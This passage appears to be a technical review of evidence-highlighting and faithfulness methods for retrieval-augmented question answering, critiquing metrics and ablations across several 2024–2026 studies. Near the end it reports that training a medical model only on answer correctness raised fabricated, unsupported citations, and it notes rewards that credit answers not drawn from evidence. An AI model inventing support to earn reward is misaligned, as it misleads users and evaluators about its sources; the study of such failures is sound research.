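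Liu and colleagues probably counted an answer as an "exact match" if it contained the reference answer. They can't have used the strict measure, which requires the two to be identical, because an identical answer also gets full marks on F1, and average F1 could then never be lower than exact match. Under the looser measure, extra words, including unsupported statements, would lower F1 but not exact match.

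The next table gives exact match for all six models, without tags and with SelfElicit.

| Model | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 → 68.5 | 64.3 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 79.4 | 59.7 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.8 → 75.9 | 66.7 → 69.2 | 78.0 → 80.0 | 59.3 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.4 → 74.3 | 61.4 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 83.6 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Mistral-12B | 59.2 → 63.6 | 51.9 → 54.9 | 72.9 → 82.6 | 54.8 → 55.3 |
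| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 → 69.1 | 58.3 → 59.6 | 77.4 → 78.1 | 62.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 → 73.3 | 60.0 → 65.6 | 79.0 → 82.1 | 62.7 → 66.8 |

Marking evidence this way raised exact match in 23 of the 24 cases. The average gain across all 24 was 3.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for tagging everything. The 9.6-point gain on HotpotQA is far from typical, and several gains are below one point. The exception was Mistral-7B on NewsQA, which lost 0.8 points and did better with everything tagged (62.0). Tagging everything also did slightly better for both Mistral models on Natural Questions.

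Mistral-7B's F1 on NewsQA rose from 32.6 to 41.7, even though its exact match was lower. Its answers across the four datasets shortened from 24 tokens to 16, so much of its F1 gain may come from leaving out extra words.

Tagging did not help more on datasets where the evidence scores were more accurate. NewsQA had the highest AUROC for all three model families but the smallest average gain in exact match, 2.4 points. TriviaQA had the lowest AUROC and an average gain of 4.0 points. The evidence labels for both datasets are rough, but the comparison suggests that something other than finding the evidence limits the benefit of tagging.

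Liu and colleagues say SelfElicit improves "grounded factuality", but they measure the improvement with exact match and F1, which don't test whether the context supports an answer. The datasets also nearly always provide a context that contains the answer, so the tests don't show what happens when SelfElicit has to tag something in a context with no evidence.

### How much depends on tagging the right sentences

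The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with HotpotQA questions, in which Liu and colleagues changed the layers used for the scores.

| Layers used, from first to last | AUROC | EM |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 59.01 | 61.86 |
| Second quarter | 74.82 | 62.57 |
| Third quarter | 91.66 | 63.57 |
| Last quarter | 91.02 | 63.43 |
| First half | 70.38 | 62.14 |
| Second half (default) | 91.55 | 64.86 |
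| All | 89.02 | 62.57 |

Using the first quarter of the layers instead of the second half lowered AUROC from about 91 to 59, not far above chance, but reduced exact match by only 3.0 points. Using the second quarter gave the same exact match as using all layers, although their AUROC differed by 14 points. Still, the three versions with the highest AUROC also had the three highest exact match scores, so the choice of sentences probably has some effect.

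This test and the main test can't have used the same questions, because the default version scores 64.86 here and 68.5 there. The exact match scores here are all multiples of 1/700, which suggests a sample of about 700 questions instead of the full 7,405. Liu and colleagues give no untagged score for this sample, so comparing the 61.86 with the plain model's 58.9 from the main test doesn't show that even poorly chosen tags provide half of the gain.

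The missing untagged baseline could change the conclusion. If it were also 3.6 points lower than in the main test, it would be about 55.3, and tags based on the first quarter of the layers would account for 6.6 of the 9.6 points gained. If it were 60, those tags would account for 1.9 of the 4.9 points gained, about as much as tagging everything added in the main test, and better selection would account for the rest.

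The evidence can also get tagged even when the AUROC is low. If the early layers spread their attention evenly, most sentences, including the evidence, will score at least half of the maximum and get tags. A cleaner test would tag the same number of random sentences for the same questions, as some of the 2026 work on separately trained highlighters does.

Two other experiments show that the placement of tags matters. When Liu and colleagues tagged individual tokens instead of sentences, exact match for Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 64.0 to 57.5 on Natural Questions, below the 59.7 of the plain prompt. On NewsQA it also fell slightly below the plain prompt. One reason is that the model splits a year such as "2002" into "200" and "2", and the method may tag only the first part. Liu and colleagues also varied α, which sets how many sentences get tags, from all of them at 0 to only the top one at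 1. Scores rose quickly as α increased from 0 and changed little between 0.5 and 1. They were highest near 0.5 for questions that need several facts and at 1 for Natural Questions.

### Adding distracting text

Liu and colleagues also used HotpotQA to compare contexts with and without distractors, which are Wikipedia passages that seem related to the question but don't help answer it. The distractors made the contexts about 15 times longer. SelfElicit still did better than the plain prompt, but both did considerably worse than they had without distractors.

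When the context included distractors, SelfElicit typically tagged less than 10% of it. This shows that most distractors score below the threshold, but it doesn't show that every tagged sentence is evidence. Liu and colleagues take the low percentage as a sign that SelfElicit ignores noise, though adding distractors would lower the percentage even if the number of tagged sentences stayed the same. For example, if two of four sentences are tagged and 40 low-scoring sentences are added, the tagged share falls from 50% to under 5%.

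If the right sentences do have tags, the lower scores are another case of a model that finds evidence and doesn't use it well.

### CARE: quoting the evidence while reasoning

A model can also identify evidence by writing it out. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CARE, a two-stage method for training models to quote the context as part of their reasoning.

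The first stage teaches the format with 7,739 examples from HotpotQA. One language model reasons its way to an answer, and a second rewrites the reasoning so that it includes all the supporting facts that annotators marked. Markers are placed around those facts. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on questions without marked evidence, with the reward

R = 0.7·R_accuracy + 0.1·R_format + 0.2·R_quotation

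R_accuracy is the F1 of the answer, and R_format rewards the required structure. The model gets R_quotation if it uses the quotation markers and everything between them appears in the context. EviOmni's reward had no such check, so it did not distinguish sentences in the documents from ones the model had made up. But CARE doesn't check relevance, so a model that quotes "Crowds lined the road" and then answers "1932" from memory gets the full reward.

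The ablation on Qwen2.5-7B separates the effects of the stages. The scores are F1, and the last column averages five datasets. CofCA contains questions about Wikipedia passages with altered facts, so a model that answers from memory should get them wrong.

| Version | HotpotQA | CofCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.47 | 58.38 | 48.25 |
| First stage only | 47.08 | 59.21 | 48.77 |
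| Reinforcement learning without the quotation reward | 62.59 | 57.26 | 54.39 |
| With the quotation reward | 64.10 | 60.60 | 56.24 |
| Full CARE, which adds harder training questions | 63.45 | 64.56 | 58.36 |

Most of the average gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, and the quotation reward adds 1.9 points. On CofCA, which uses altered passages, training without the quotation reward left the model slightly worse than the original at following the text, and with the reward the score rose by 3.3 points. CofCA comes closer to measuring faithfulness than the other datasets do, because only the supplied text contains the expected answer. The harder training questions added another 4.0 points on CofCA, so the quotation reward explains only part of the full method's improvement.

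Wang and colleagues also compared the quotations with HotpotQA's supporting facts and found more word overlap for CARE than for the other versions. The first training stage used supporting facts from the same dataset, so this was a favourable test. The overlap also doesn't show whether the answers depended on the quotations.

### AREA: deciding whether and how much to mark

SelfElicit marks evidence for every question, but only once, before the answer begins. In *Layers, Sinks, and Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed AREA, a more flexible method for models that answer questions about images using retrieved text. They compared it with *Look Twice* (2026), which also scores sentences by their average attention. In their comparison, Look Twice always tagged one sentence and cropped the image around the relevant object.

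AREA makes three decisions about the text:

- **How many sentences to tag.** It normalises the sentence scores to add up to one and computes their entropy H, which is higher the more evenly the scores are spread. The number of tagged sentences is about 2^H, up to a limit of three. Scores of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 give a value of about 2.5, and four equal scores give 4, which the limit reduces to 3.
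- **Whether to tag them.** After the first 50 questions, AREA adds tags only if the selected sentences receive no larger a share of the attention than is typical of earlier questions in the dataset.
- **When to choose again.** If attention to the documents becomes unusually scattered while the model is writing, AREA selects sentences again and inserts them at that point, up to four times per answer.

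The third decision addresses a weakness of RBG, whose copy distribution stays the same for the whole answer. For a question about both the bridge's opening and its toll, AREA could supply the sentence about the opening first and the one about the toll later. The second decision is harder to justify because it treats high attention as a sign that the model is already using the evidence, whereas SelfElicit's central finding is that a model can attend to evidence and still answer wrongly.

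The gains from this flexibility are small. Across nine models, Look Twice raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.1 to 5.3 points over the plain models, and AREA added about 0.6 more. In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 28.4 on three of these benchmarks. Fixing the amount of evidence lowered the average to 27.9, always marking it gave 28.0, and never choosing again gave 28.1. The first two changes also affected the image crop, so only the third isolates the text's effect. On ViQuAE, one of the three benchmarks, that effect was 0.3 points, or about four of 1,257 questions.

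These scores also don't show whether the answers came from the marked sentences. In one of the successes that Wang, Zhang and colleagues present, the model with AREA was asked which British actor played Odysseus in the 2004 film *Troy* and correctly answered "Sean Bean". The passages printed with the answer discuss Homer's hero and the origin of his name, but mention neither the film nor the actor.

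## 2026: training a separate highlighter for a fixed language model

SelfElicit needs the generator's attention weights, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, train a second, smaller model to place the tags. Their system, HiLight, leaves the generator unchanged and uses only its answers.

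In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. The context describes Kirton End as a hamlet in the Boston district of Lincolnshire, and another passage gives the population of the town of Boston as 35,124. The generator answered "341" without tags and "35,124" when both facts were tagged.

### From token scores to tags

In most of the experiments, the generator is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The highlighter for HotpotQA is a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. HiLight works in five steps:

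1. The highlighter processes the question and the documents together and gives each document token a probability of being important.
2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens, up to a budget of 15% of the text in question answering.
3. It merges the selected tokens into spans, bridging gaps of up to ten tokens.
4. It inserts a marker before and after each span.
5. The generator receives the question and the full text, with a note that the markers show emphasised evidence, and writes the answer.

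The probability for token i is

p_i = σ(w·LayerNorm(h_i))

where h_i is the highlighter's vector for the token, LayerNorm rescales the vector, training sets w, and σ is the sigmoid function. Most of the highlighter's own weights stay fixed too. Training adjusts only the scoring layer and some small matrices added to the attention layers.

The four sentences about the bridge contain 20 words, so if each word is one token, the 15% budget is three tokens. If the highlighter picks "bridge", "opened" and "1932", the merging step adds the "in" between "opened" and "1932". The tags then enclose "bridge opened in 1932", so the merged spans can cover more than 15% of the text.

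Like Provence, HiLight can give every token of a useless document a low probability, but it tags the top 15% anyway. SQuAD 2.0, one of the test sets, includes questions that the passage can't answer. Exact match on it still rose from 0.586 to 0.661, but Li and colleagues don't report results for the unanswerable questions separately.

### Learning from the generator's answers

Nobody tells the highlighter which words are evidence. For each training question it draws four random selections, picking each token with probability p_i and dropping the lowest-scoring ones if it exceeds the budget. The generator then answers the question four times, once with each set of tags. The reward is the average of exact match and F1 for its answer. As in EviOmni, training turns each reward into an advantage by normalising it against the rewards for the same question. Selections with a positive advantage become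 more likely and those with a negative one become less likely. For the bridge question, the four attempts might look like this:

| Selected words | Generator's answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened in 1932 | 1932 | 1 | +1 |
| bridge in 1923 | 1923 | 0 | −1 |
| ended in 1950 | 1923 | 0 | −1 |
| Crowds lined the | 1932 | 1 | +1 |

The last selection earns credit by luck, since the generator got the year right without help from the tags. Over thousands of questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out. When all four answers are equally good, every advantage is zero, so the highlighter learns almost nothing from questions the generator can answer from memory. Two smaller loss terms still apply. One discourages the probabilities from settling too early, and the other keeps their average near the budget.

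RBG's loss rewarded sentences for overlapping with the reference answer. If that answer was "1932", the sentence "The mayor cut the ribbon three years after the crash of 1929" got no reward. HiLight rewards tagging this sentence if the tag leads the generator to answer "1932".

But the new signal doesn't test whether the highlighted text supports the answer either. Highlighting "Contrary to legend, no bridge opened in 1932" earns the full reward if the generator picks up the year and overlooks the denial. RECOMP's labels had the same weakness because they also came from the generator's success. Unlike EviOmni, HiLight at least can't invent evidence, because it only tags words already in the documents.

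Keeping the generator fixed also makes the results easier to interpret, because any change in the answers has to come from HiLight's tags. RBG trains its reader and generator together, so a better score could come from either.

Training the highlighter for HotpotQA took one pass through 10,000 questions and used 40,000 answers from the generator. The prompt-optimisation methods that Li and colleagues used as baselines needed between 80,000 and 400,000 answers.

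### The HotpotQA controls

The main test used all 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's validation set, with distractor passages included. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-14B is the generator in every row.

| Input to the generator | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, no tags | 0.556 | 0.706 |
| Full text, random tags | 0.521 | 0.635 |
| Only the text that HiLight selected | 0.525 | 0.658 |
| Only sentences from a selector trained for deletion | 0.563 | 0.707 |
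| Only the top sentences from an ordinary reranker | 0.568 | 0.710 |
| Full text, tags from a trained model that lists sentence numbers | 0.572 | 0.712 |
| Full text, no tags, trained prompt vectors | 0.587 | 0.727 |
| Full text, tags from HiLight | 0.606 | 0.741 |
| Full text, tags on sentences chosen by GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.766 |

HiLight raised exact match by 5.0 points, a relative gain of 9%. Li and colleagues resampled the test questions to estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 10.8% for the relative gain. This interval doesn't reflect how much the result would vary if they trained the highlighter again.

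Random tags, a control that the RBG experiments lacked, lowered exact match by 3.5 points and F1 by 7.1. The drop confirms that the generator responds to the tags, and it rules out that the generator benefits just from seeing tags or from being told that the text contains important evidence.

But the random control may exaggerate how much the choice of words matters. Li and colleagues don't say whether they drew random tokens or random spans. If they drew tokens independently and then applied the usual merging step, the tags would enclose about 58% of the text, in about 50 pieces for every 2,000 tokens. HiLight's tags are much less scattered because its high scores cluster in a few places. In the SelfElicit experiments, tagging separate tokens lowered scores below those of the plain prompt on two datasets. Moving HiLight's own spans to random positions would have kept the number and length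 of the tags the same.

The row with trained prompt vectors shows how much a system can gain without selecting any evidence. Li and colleagues put 32 artificial tokens in front of the prompt and trained their vectors on 10,000 HotpotQA answers. That alone raised exact match by 3.1 points, presumably in part because the generator learned how HotpotQA answers are worded. Better instructions also helped, and the best automatically written prompt reached 0.593, only 1.3 points below HiLight.

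Some of HiLight's gain may also come from wording answers more like the reference. When an answer that shared no words with the reference becomes identical to it, F1 and exact match rise equally. HiLight raised exact match by 5.0 points but F1 by only 3.5, so either some of the newly correct answers already shared words with the reference, or other answers lost overlap. Exact match makes up half of the reward, which encourages the highlighter to mark the exact phrase used in the reference answer.

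GPT-5 mini received no such training, and its tags raised F1 slightly more than exact match (6.0 points against 5.6). It chose sentences from a numbered list, and the same generator then answered from the tagged text. Its lead over HiLight shows that selection could still improve, but not how much selection alone can help, because such a strong model could work out the answer first and then choose the sentences that contain it. When GPT-5 mini answered the questions directly, it scored 0.646 on exact match and 0.809 on F1, better than Qwen3-14B did with its help. None of the experiments tagged HotpotQA's annotated supporting facts, which would have given a cleaner upper limit.

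### Marking compared with deleting

When the generator received only the text HiLight had selected, exact match was 8.1 points lower than when it received the full text with that selection tagged, and 3.1 points lower than with no selection.

This comparison puts deletion at a disadvantage, because the highlighter was trained to choose words for a generator that also received the rest of the text. In the Kirton End example, one sentence reads "The town itself had a population of 35,124", and another establishes that the town is Boston. A highlighter can leave the sentence about Boston untagged without harm if the generator still receives it. If the system deletes that sentence, the generator receives the population figure but not the name of the town.

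Li and colleagues therefore trained another selector specifically to delete sentences. It had the same architecture, training questions, reward and number of generator calls as HiLight, but the rewarded answers were based only on the sentences it kept. It scored 0.563, 3.8 points above deleting with HiLight's selection but 4.3 points below HiLight. An off-the-shelf reranker not adapted to HotpotQA did just as well, so training for deletion seems to have gained little over an existing tool.

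The 4.3-point gap is not clear evidence that marking itself is better, because the deletion selector kept whole sentences while HiLight tags spans of any length. The language model that listed sentence numbers was trained with the same reward and also tagged whole sentences. It scored 0.572, less than one point above deletion. That comparison isn't clean either, because one selector works by scoring and the other by writing out numbers. GPT-5 mini's result shows that tagging whole sentences can work very well if the sentences are chosen well. None of the controls is a flexible pruner like Provence.

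Deletion did better on a recommendation task, in which the system ranked 40 candidates to predict a shopper's next beauty product from a long history of reviews. The score is the share of shoppers whose next purchase was in the top ten. It was 2.26% without tags, 2.74% when the generator received only the selected text, and 2.88% with tags. The scores are low because the candidates included the right product for only 1,000 of the 18,633 shoppers, which limited any method to 5.4%. Deletion kept most of the benefit, perhaps because one remark in a review, such as a wish for a brush cleaner with better grip, can be useful without the text around it.

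*Look Twice* includes a similar comparison for questions about images. For one of its models, keeping only the selected evidence instead of tagging it in the full text raised scores by 2.3 to 2.5 points on InfoSeek but lowered them by 0.6 to 1.2 points on E-VQA. Combining highlighting with selective filtering worked best on both datasets.

### Do the tags mark the evidence?

The highlighter was not trained on HotpotQA's supporting-fact annotations, so they can be used to check it directly. The table compares highlighters of different sizes. "Overlap" is the F1 between the tokens a highlighter scored above 0.5 and the tokens in the supporting facts.

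| Highlighter parameters | Overlap | EM of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.68 | 0.593 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.75 | 0.597 |
| 4 billion | 0.77 | 0.606 |
| 8 billion | 0.78 | 0.609 |

This is substantial agreement for a model that learned only from whether answers were right. The 4-billion-parameter version had a precision of 84% and covered 72% of the supporting text, so the highlighter probably doesn't just tag the answer phrase.

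The overlap was measured on the scores, but the generator receives tags, which go on the top 15% of tokens whatever their scores. If supporting facts make up 5% of a text and the full 15% is tagged, at most a third of the tagged tokens can be evidence. The tags can therefore be much less precise than the 84% measured for tokens scoring above 0.5.

Better selection improved the answers only modestly. From the smallest highlighter to the largest, overlap rose by ten points and exact match by 1.6. Compared with the untagged text, the smallest highlighter raised exact match by 3.7 points and the largest by 5.3. SelfElicit's results were similar, in that how well it ranked the evidence varied widely but its accuracy varied little.

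In a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, HiLight corrected 63 answers that had been wrong without tags and spoiled 20 that had been right. Li and colleagues blame misleading tags for 16.5% of failures. In about twice as many, 33.8%, the highlighter tagged the relevant evidence but the generator still answered wrongly. They present these percentages as shares of the spoiled answers, but 16.5% of 20 is 3.3 answers, so the percentages must refer to a larger group. That group may be all of HiLight's wrong answers, since its exact-match score implies about 394 in 1,000 questions, and 65 and 133 of those would match the reported percentages.

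All of these experiments measure the accuracy of short answers, which in HotpotQA are typically a name, a date or a number. None measures faithfulness, that is, whether the documents support what the generator wrote. None requires the generator to write a paragraph, which could contain unsupported statements alongside the right name.

Li and colleagues call the tags auditable because a person can inspect which text the highlighter emphasised. But the tags don't show which text the generator used. In one of their biomedical examples, the question is whether wastewater treatment plants release large amounts of a certain drug-resistant strain of *E. coli* into the environment. The generator answered "no" without tags and "yes", the correct answer, with them. The passages printed with the example say that the study analysed a city's wastewater network, and that urban wastewater contained more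 *E. coli* than hospital wastewater. They don't say how much the treatment plants release, so they give little support for the "yes" answer.

### Longer texts

The argument for highlighting is that models overlook evidence surrounded by irrelevant text. If so, tags should help more as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues tested this by adding distractor documents to the HotpotQA contexts, which are about 2,000 tokens each.

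| Context length (tokens) | EM without tags | EM with HiLight | Gain | F1 without tags | F1 with HiLight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 0.556 | 0.606 | 0.050 | 0.706 | 0.741 | 0.035 |
| About 8,000 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 0.026 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.027 |
| About 16,000 | 0.518 | 0.542 | 0.024 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| About 32,000 | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.020 | 0.656 | 0.682 | 0.026 |

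HiLight helped at every context length, but its gain in exact match fell by about half at 8,000 tokens and kept shrinking as contexts grew longer. From the shortest context to the longest, exact match dropped by 4.4 points without tags and 7.4 points with them. The tags improved the answers but did not make the generator more resistant to distracting text.

One reason is that the highlighter finds less of the evidence in longer contexts. In a separate test on 300 questions, it picked four sentences from each context. With distractors from other questions, those four covered 75.5% of the annotated sentences at 8,000 tokens and 68.9% at 32,000. Coverage was lower, at 70.6% and 66.6%, when the extra text came from the same Wikipedia articles as the original passages. HotpotQA questions depend on two passages, and with this same-article text the highlighter selected supporting sentences from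 both in only 47% of cases at 32,000 tokens.

The budget probably contributes too. It is a share of the text, so a 15% budget allows 300 tokens in a 2,000-token context and 4,800 in a 32,000-token context, while the amount of evidence stays the same. If the main test kept that budget, most of the tagged text in the longest contexts must have been irrelevant. Li and colleagues list a budget that adapts to each question as future work.

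The gains also depended somewhat on the prompt. The standard prompt puts the question before the documents. Putting the documents first left the gain in exact match about the same (5.2 points) but raised the gain in F1 from 3.5 to 5.4 points, which fits the idea that tags are most useful when the generator has to process the documents before the question. With a minimal prompt that specified only the answer format, the gain in exact match was 1.8 points, perhaps because the generator had no explanation of the tags.

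### Stronger models

A highlighter trained with one generator can place tags for any other, because the tags are ordinary text. Li and colleagues took the HotpotQA highlighter trained with Qwen3-14B and used it unchanged with commercial models. For GPT-5 mini, exact match rose from 0.646 to 0.657, a relative gain of 1.70%, and F1 rose by 1.11%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the relative gains were 17.78% in exact match and 19.39% in F1. Both scores also rose for GPT-5 at its low and high reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

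Li and colleagues report the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 as changes relative to an untagged score, which they don't give. A gain of 17.78% is 0.08 if the untagged score was 0.45 and almost 0.12 if it was 0.65. A low untagged score could also reflect answer style more than missed evidence. A correct answer written as a full sentence gets no credit on exact match and little on F1, so tags that prompt the model to repeat only the marked phrase would raise both scores without making its answers more accurate.

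Within each family, stronger models gained less. Li and colleagues suggest that these models already find more of the evidence on their own, but acknowledge that confirming the trend would require uncertainty estimates for the differences. They give an interval only for GPT-5 mini, whose relative gain in exact match was probably between 0.45% and 2.13%. If the full GPT-5 gained less, its improvement was at most about one answer in a hundred.

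Li and colleagues tried the highlighter trained for the recommendation task with five other open models, and model size didn't predict the gains. The largest, Llama-3-70B, gained the most of the five, with a relative improvement of 19.2% in the share of correct products in the top ten. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter models gained 13.1%, 13.7% and 8.8%, compared with 27.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model that the highlighter was trained with. Some of what a highlighter learns therefore seems to be specific to the model it was trained with.

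When each of the five models tagged the evidence itself before answering, the same score improved by 3.1% to 7.9%, less than with HiLight in every case. None of the comparisons includes SelfElicit, so it is unclear whether tags from a trained highlighter are better than tags based on the generator's own attention.

A highlighter transfers less well to new questions than to new generators. When Li and colleagues applied the HotpotQA highlighter to SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose by 3.6% in relative terms, compared with 12.8% for a highlighter trained on SQuAD 2.0. Anyone using HiLight for a new kind of task would probably have to retrain it, which requires several thousand questions with known answers.

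Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models in these tests. Nobody appears to have published HiLight results for the stronger models released since.

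## 2025 and 2026: removing the evidence to test whether answers depend on it

HiLight's tags made answers on HotpotQA more accurate, but accuracy alone can't show where an answer came from. If a highlighter tags "The bridge opened in 1932" and the generator answers "1932", the year may have come from that sentence or from the generator's training. A direct test is to remove or change the sentence and ask again.

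| Documents given to the model | Answer if the model uses the sentence | Answer if it relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1932 | 1932 |
| "The bridge opened in 1932" removed | No answer | 1932 |
| The year in that sentence changed to 1935 | 1935 | 1932 |
| "Crowds lined the road" removed | 1932 | 1932 |

A model might also answer "1923" after the sentence about the opening is removed. Its answer would then depend on the documents, but on the wrong sentence, when the model should abstain.

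In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConFiQA, a dataset whose passages contain deliberately altered facts. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer for only 36% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B for 55%. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer answer sentences that the passages support, it reached 85%.

### Why removal needs controls

As in leave-one-out mining, removing a sentence does not change the answer if another sentence gives the same fact. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates how much each sentence contributes to an answer, lists this among its limitations. Removing a sentence can also change what a pronoun refers to. If a passage reads "The tower opened in 1920. Work on the bridge took nine years. It opened in 1932," removing the middle sentence makes "it" refer to the tower, and the last sentence becomes false.

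Removing evidence also shortens the text and shifts everything after the gap, which can affect the model by itself. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) therefore treats the effect of a removal as a matter of degree, not as proof of dependence. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), which studies systems that search a graph of linked facts, controls for this by comparing the removal of items a system cited with the removal of the same number of uncited items. Only the difference between the two effects can be attributed to the cited evidence.

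Researchers can also measure the effect on the probability of an answer, which may change before the answer itself does. *SelfCite* (2025) scores the sentences E that a model cites for a statement r, where C is the full set of documents:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

If "1932" has a probability of 0.8 with all the documents, 0.2 without the cited sentence and 0.7 with that sentence alone, necessity is 1.39 and sufficiency is −0.13. *SelfCite* adds the two and uses the total, here 1.25, as a reward to train models to cite better.

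### Removing cited sentences round by round

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the removal test to fact-checking. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences it used. The test then deletes the cited sentences and repeats the question, for four rounds after the first answer. Every claim starts out with enough evidence for a verdict, so a model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone.

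If a_r is the share of claims with the correct original verdict after r removals, the three scores are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a_1/a_0

end-state score = 1 − a_4/a_0

ideal offset = 1 − (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)/4

Higher is better for all three. If a model gets 90% of claims right at first and still gets 45% right after one removal, its immediate sensitivity is 50%.

Deng and colleagues also propose a training method, REAL, which uses each claim twice. The model first learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. It then receives the same text without the evidence and learns to answer "not enough information". Because human annotators often mark only some of the relevant sentences, three other language models look for additional ones, and REAL adds any sentence that at least two of them select.

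The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER. The last column follows from the other two.

| Version | Accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | Correct verdict after one removal (share of all claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.08% | 43.79% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75% | 85.8% |
| REAL without the evidence-removed cases | 96.06% | 10.80% | 85.7% |
| Full REAL | 95.66% | 99.06% | 0.9% |

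Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore respond to missing evidence in opposite ways. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but less sensitive to its evidence.

This doesn't mean that 86% of the fine-tuned model's verdicts came from memory. Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label is "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of that label. It may have learned to always choose between the other two. The remaining sentences may also have supported some verdicts, because the evidence was redundant or the model had cited the wrong sentence. The study didn't remove uncited sentences as a control, so part of REAL's high score could come from responding to gaps in the text.

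The training carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, with immediate sensitivity between 92% and 96%, though REAL had trained only on FEVER. In Deng and colleagues' ablation, including the evidence-removed cases lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on FEVER, about 2 points on the science and COVID-19 claims, and 9.9 points on the climate claims (from 84.79% to 74.86%), although they say the training didn't reduce accuracy.

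### Four versions of the same question

Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tested removal and contradiction together. The benchmark has 40 SQuAD questions, each with four sets of documents:

- With the supporting passage, the model should answer and cite it.
- With unrelated passages added, it should do the same.
- With the support removed and only unrelated passages left, it should abstain.
- With the support and a passage that contradicts it, it should report the conflict.

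The strictest score, quartet consistency, is the share of questions where the model handles all four versions correctly. Deswal tried a plain prompt and one with an instruction to first classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

| Model | Prompt | Abstains after removal | Reports the conflict | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 100% | 80% | 50% |
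| Qwen2.5-7B | Classify first | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 100% | 70% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Classify first | 90% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 100% | 95% | 87.5% |

Asking for a classification made the two smaller models much less consistent, but in different ways. After removal, Qwen usually reported a conflict that didn't exist, while Llama answered 31 of the 40 questions that had contradictory evidence as if there were no conflict. Gemini's results differed between the two prompts on one question. Qwen's answer accuracy was 73.8% with both prompts, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed its problem.

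Deswal also reports "evidence removal sensitivity", the share of questions that a model answers correctly with the evidence and declines without it. With the plain prompt, this was 75% for Qwen, 82.5% for Llama and 92.5% for Gemini. All three models declined every question when the evidence was removed, so their scores fell below 100% only because of wrong answers or citations when it was present. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that depend on evidence.

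Llama-3.1-8B abstained on all 40 questions here, yet in the fact-checking study it kept 56% of its correct verdicts after one removal. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Deswal's removal leaves only passages on other subjects, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird* for a question about the Sichuan earthquake, so the missing evidence is easy to detect. Deleting a cited sentence usually leaves other text on the same subject. A claim, unlike a question, also supplies a possible answer for the model to confirm. A removal test for sentence scores should therefore leave the surrounding passage in place, as when only the sentence about the bridge's opening is removed from document A.

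### Correct answers with invented support

Training can make answers more accurate and less faithful at the same time. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, summarize the evidence with citations, and answer a question. They define the fabrication rate as the share of claims in the summary that have no citation or that the cited passages don't support. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and two physicians agreed with it on 91% of a sample.

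| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating selected examples only | 69.64% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarding only correct answers | 74.56% | 31.8% |
| Full reward without its faithfulness parts | 74.80% | 28.5% |
| Full reward | 75.12% | 4.7% |

Removing the faithfulness parts from the reward raised fabrication from 4.7% to 28.5% but lowered accuracy by only 0.32 points, so an evaluation based on accuracy would have shown almost none of this change.

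To compute the faithfulness reward, a separate model estimates how likely each claim's cited passages are to support it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward is the average of the scores. Otherwise, it is −0.5, and the model being trained also loses the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The faithfulness reward has a weight of 0.5, so a correct answer with claims scoring 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 1.44. If the second claim scored 0.30 instead, the total would be 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. These totals leave out two smaller terms, one for relevant searches and one for keeping searches few.

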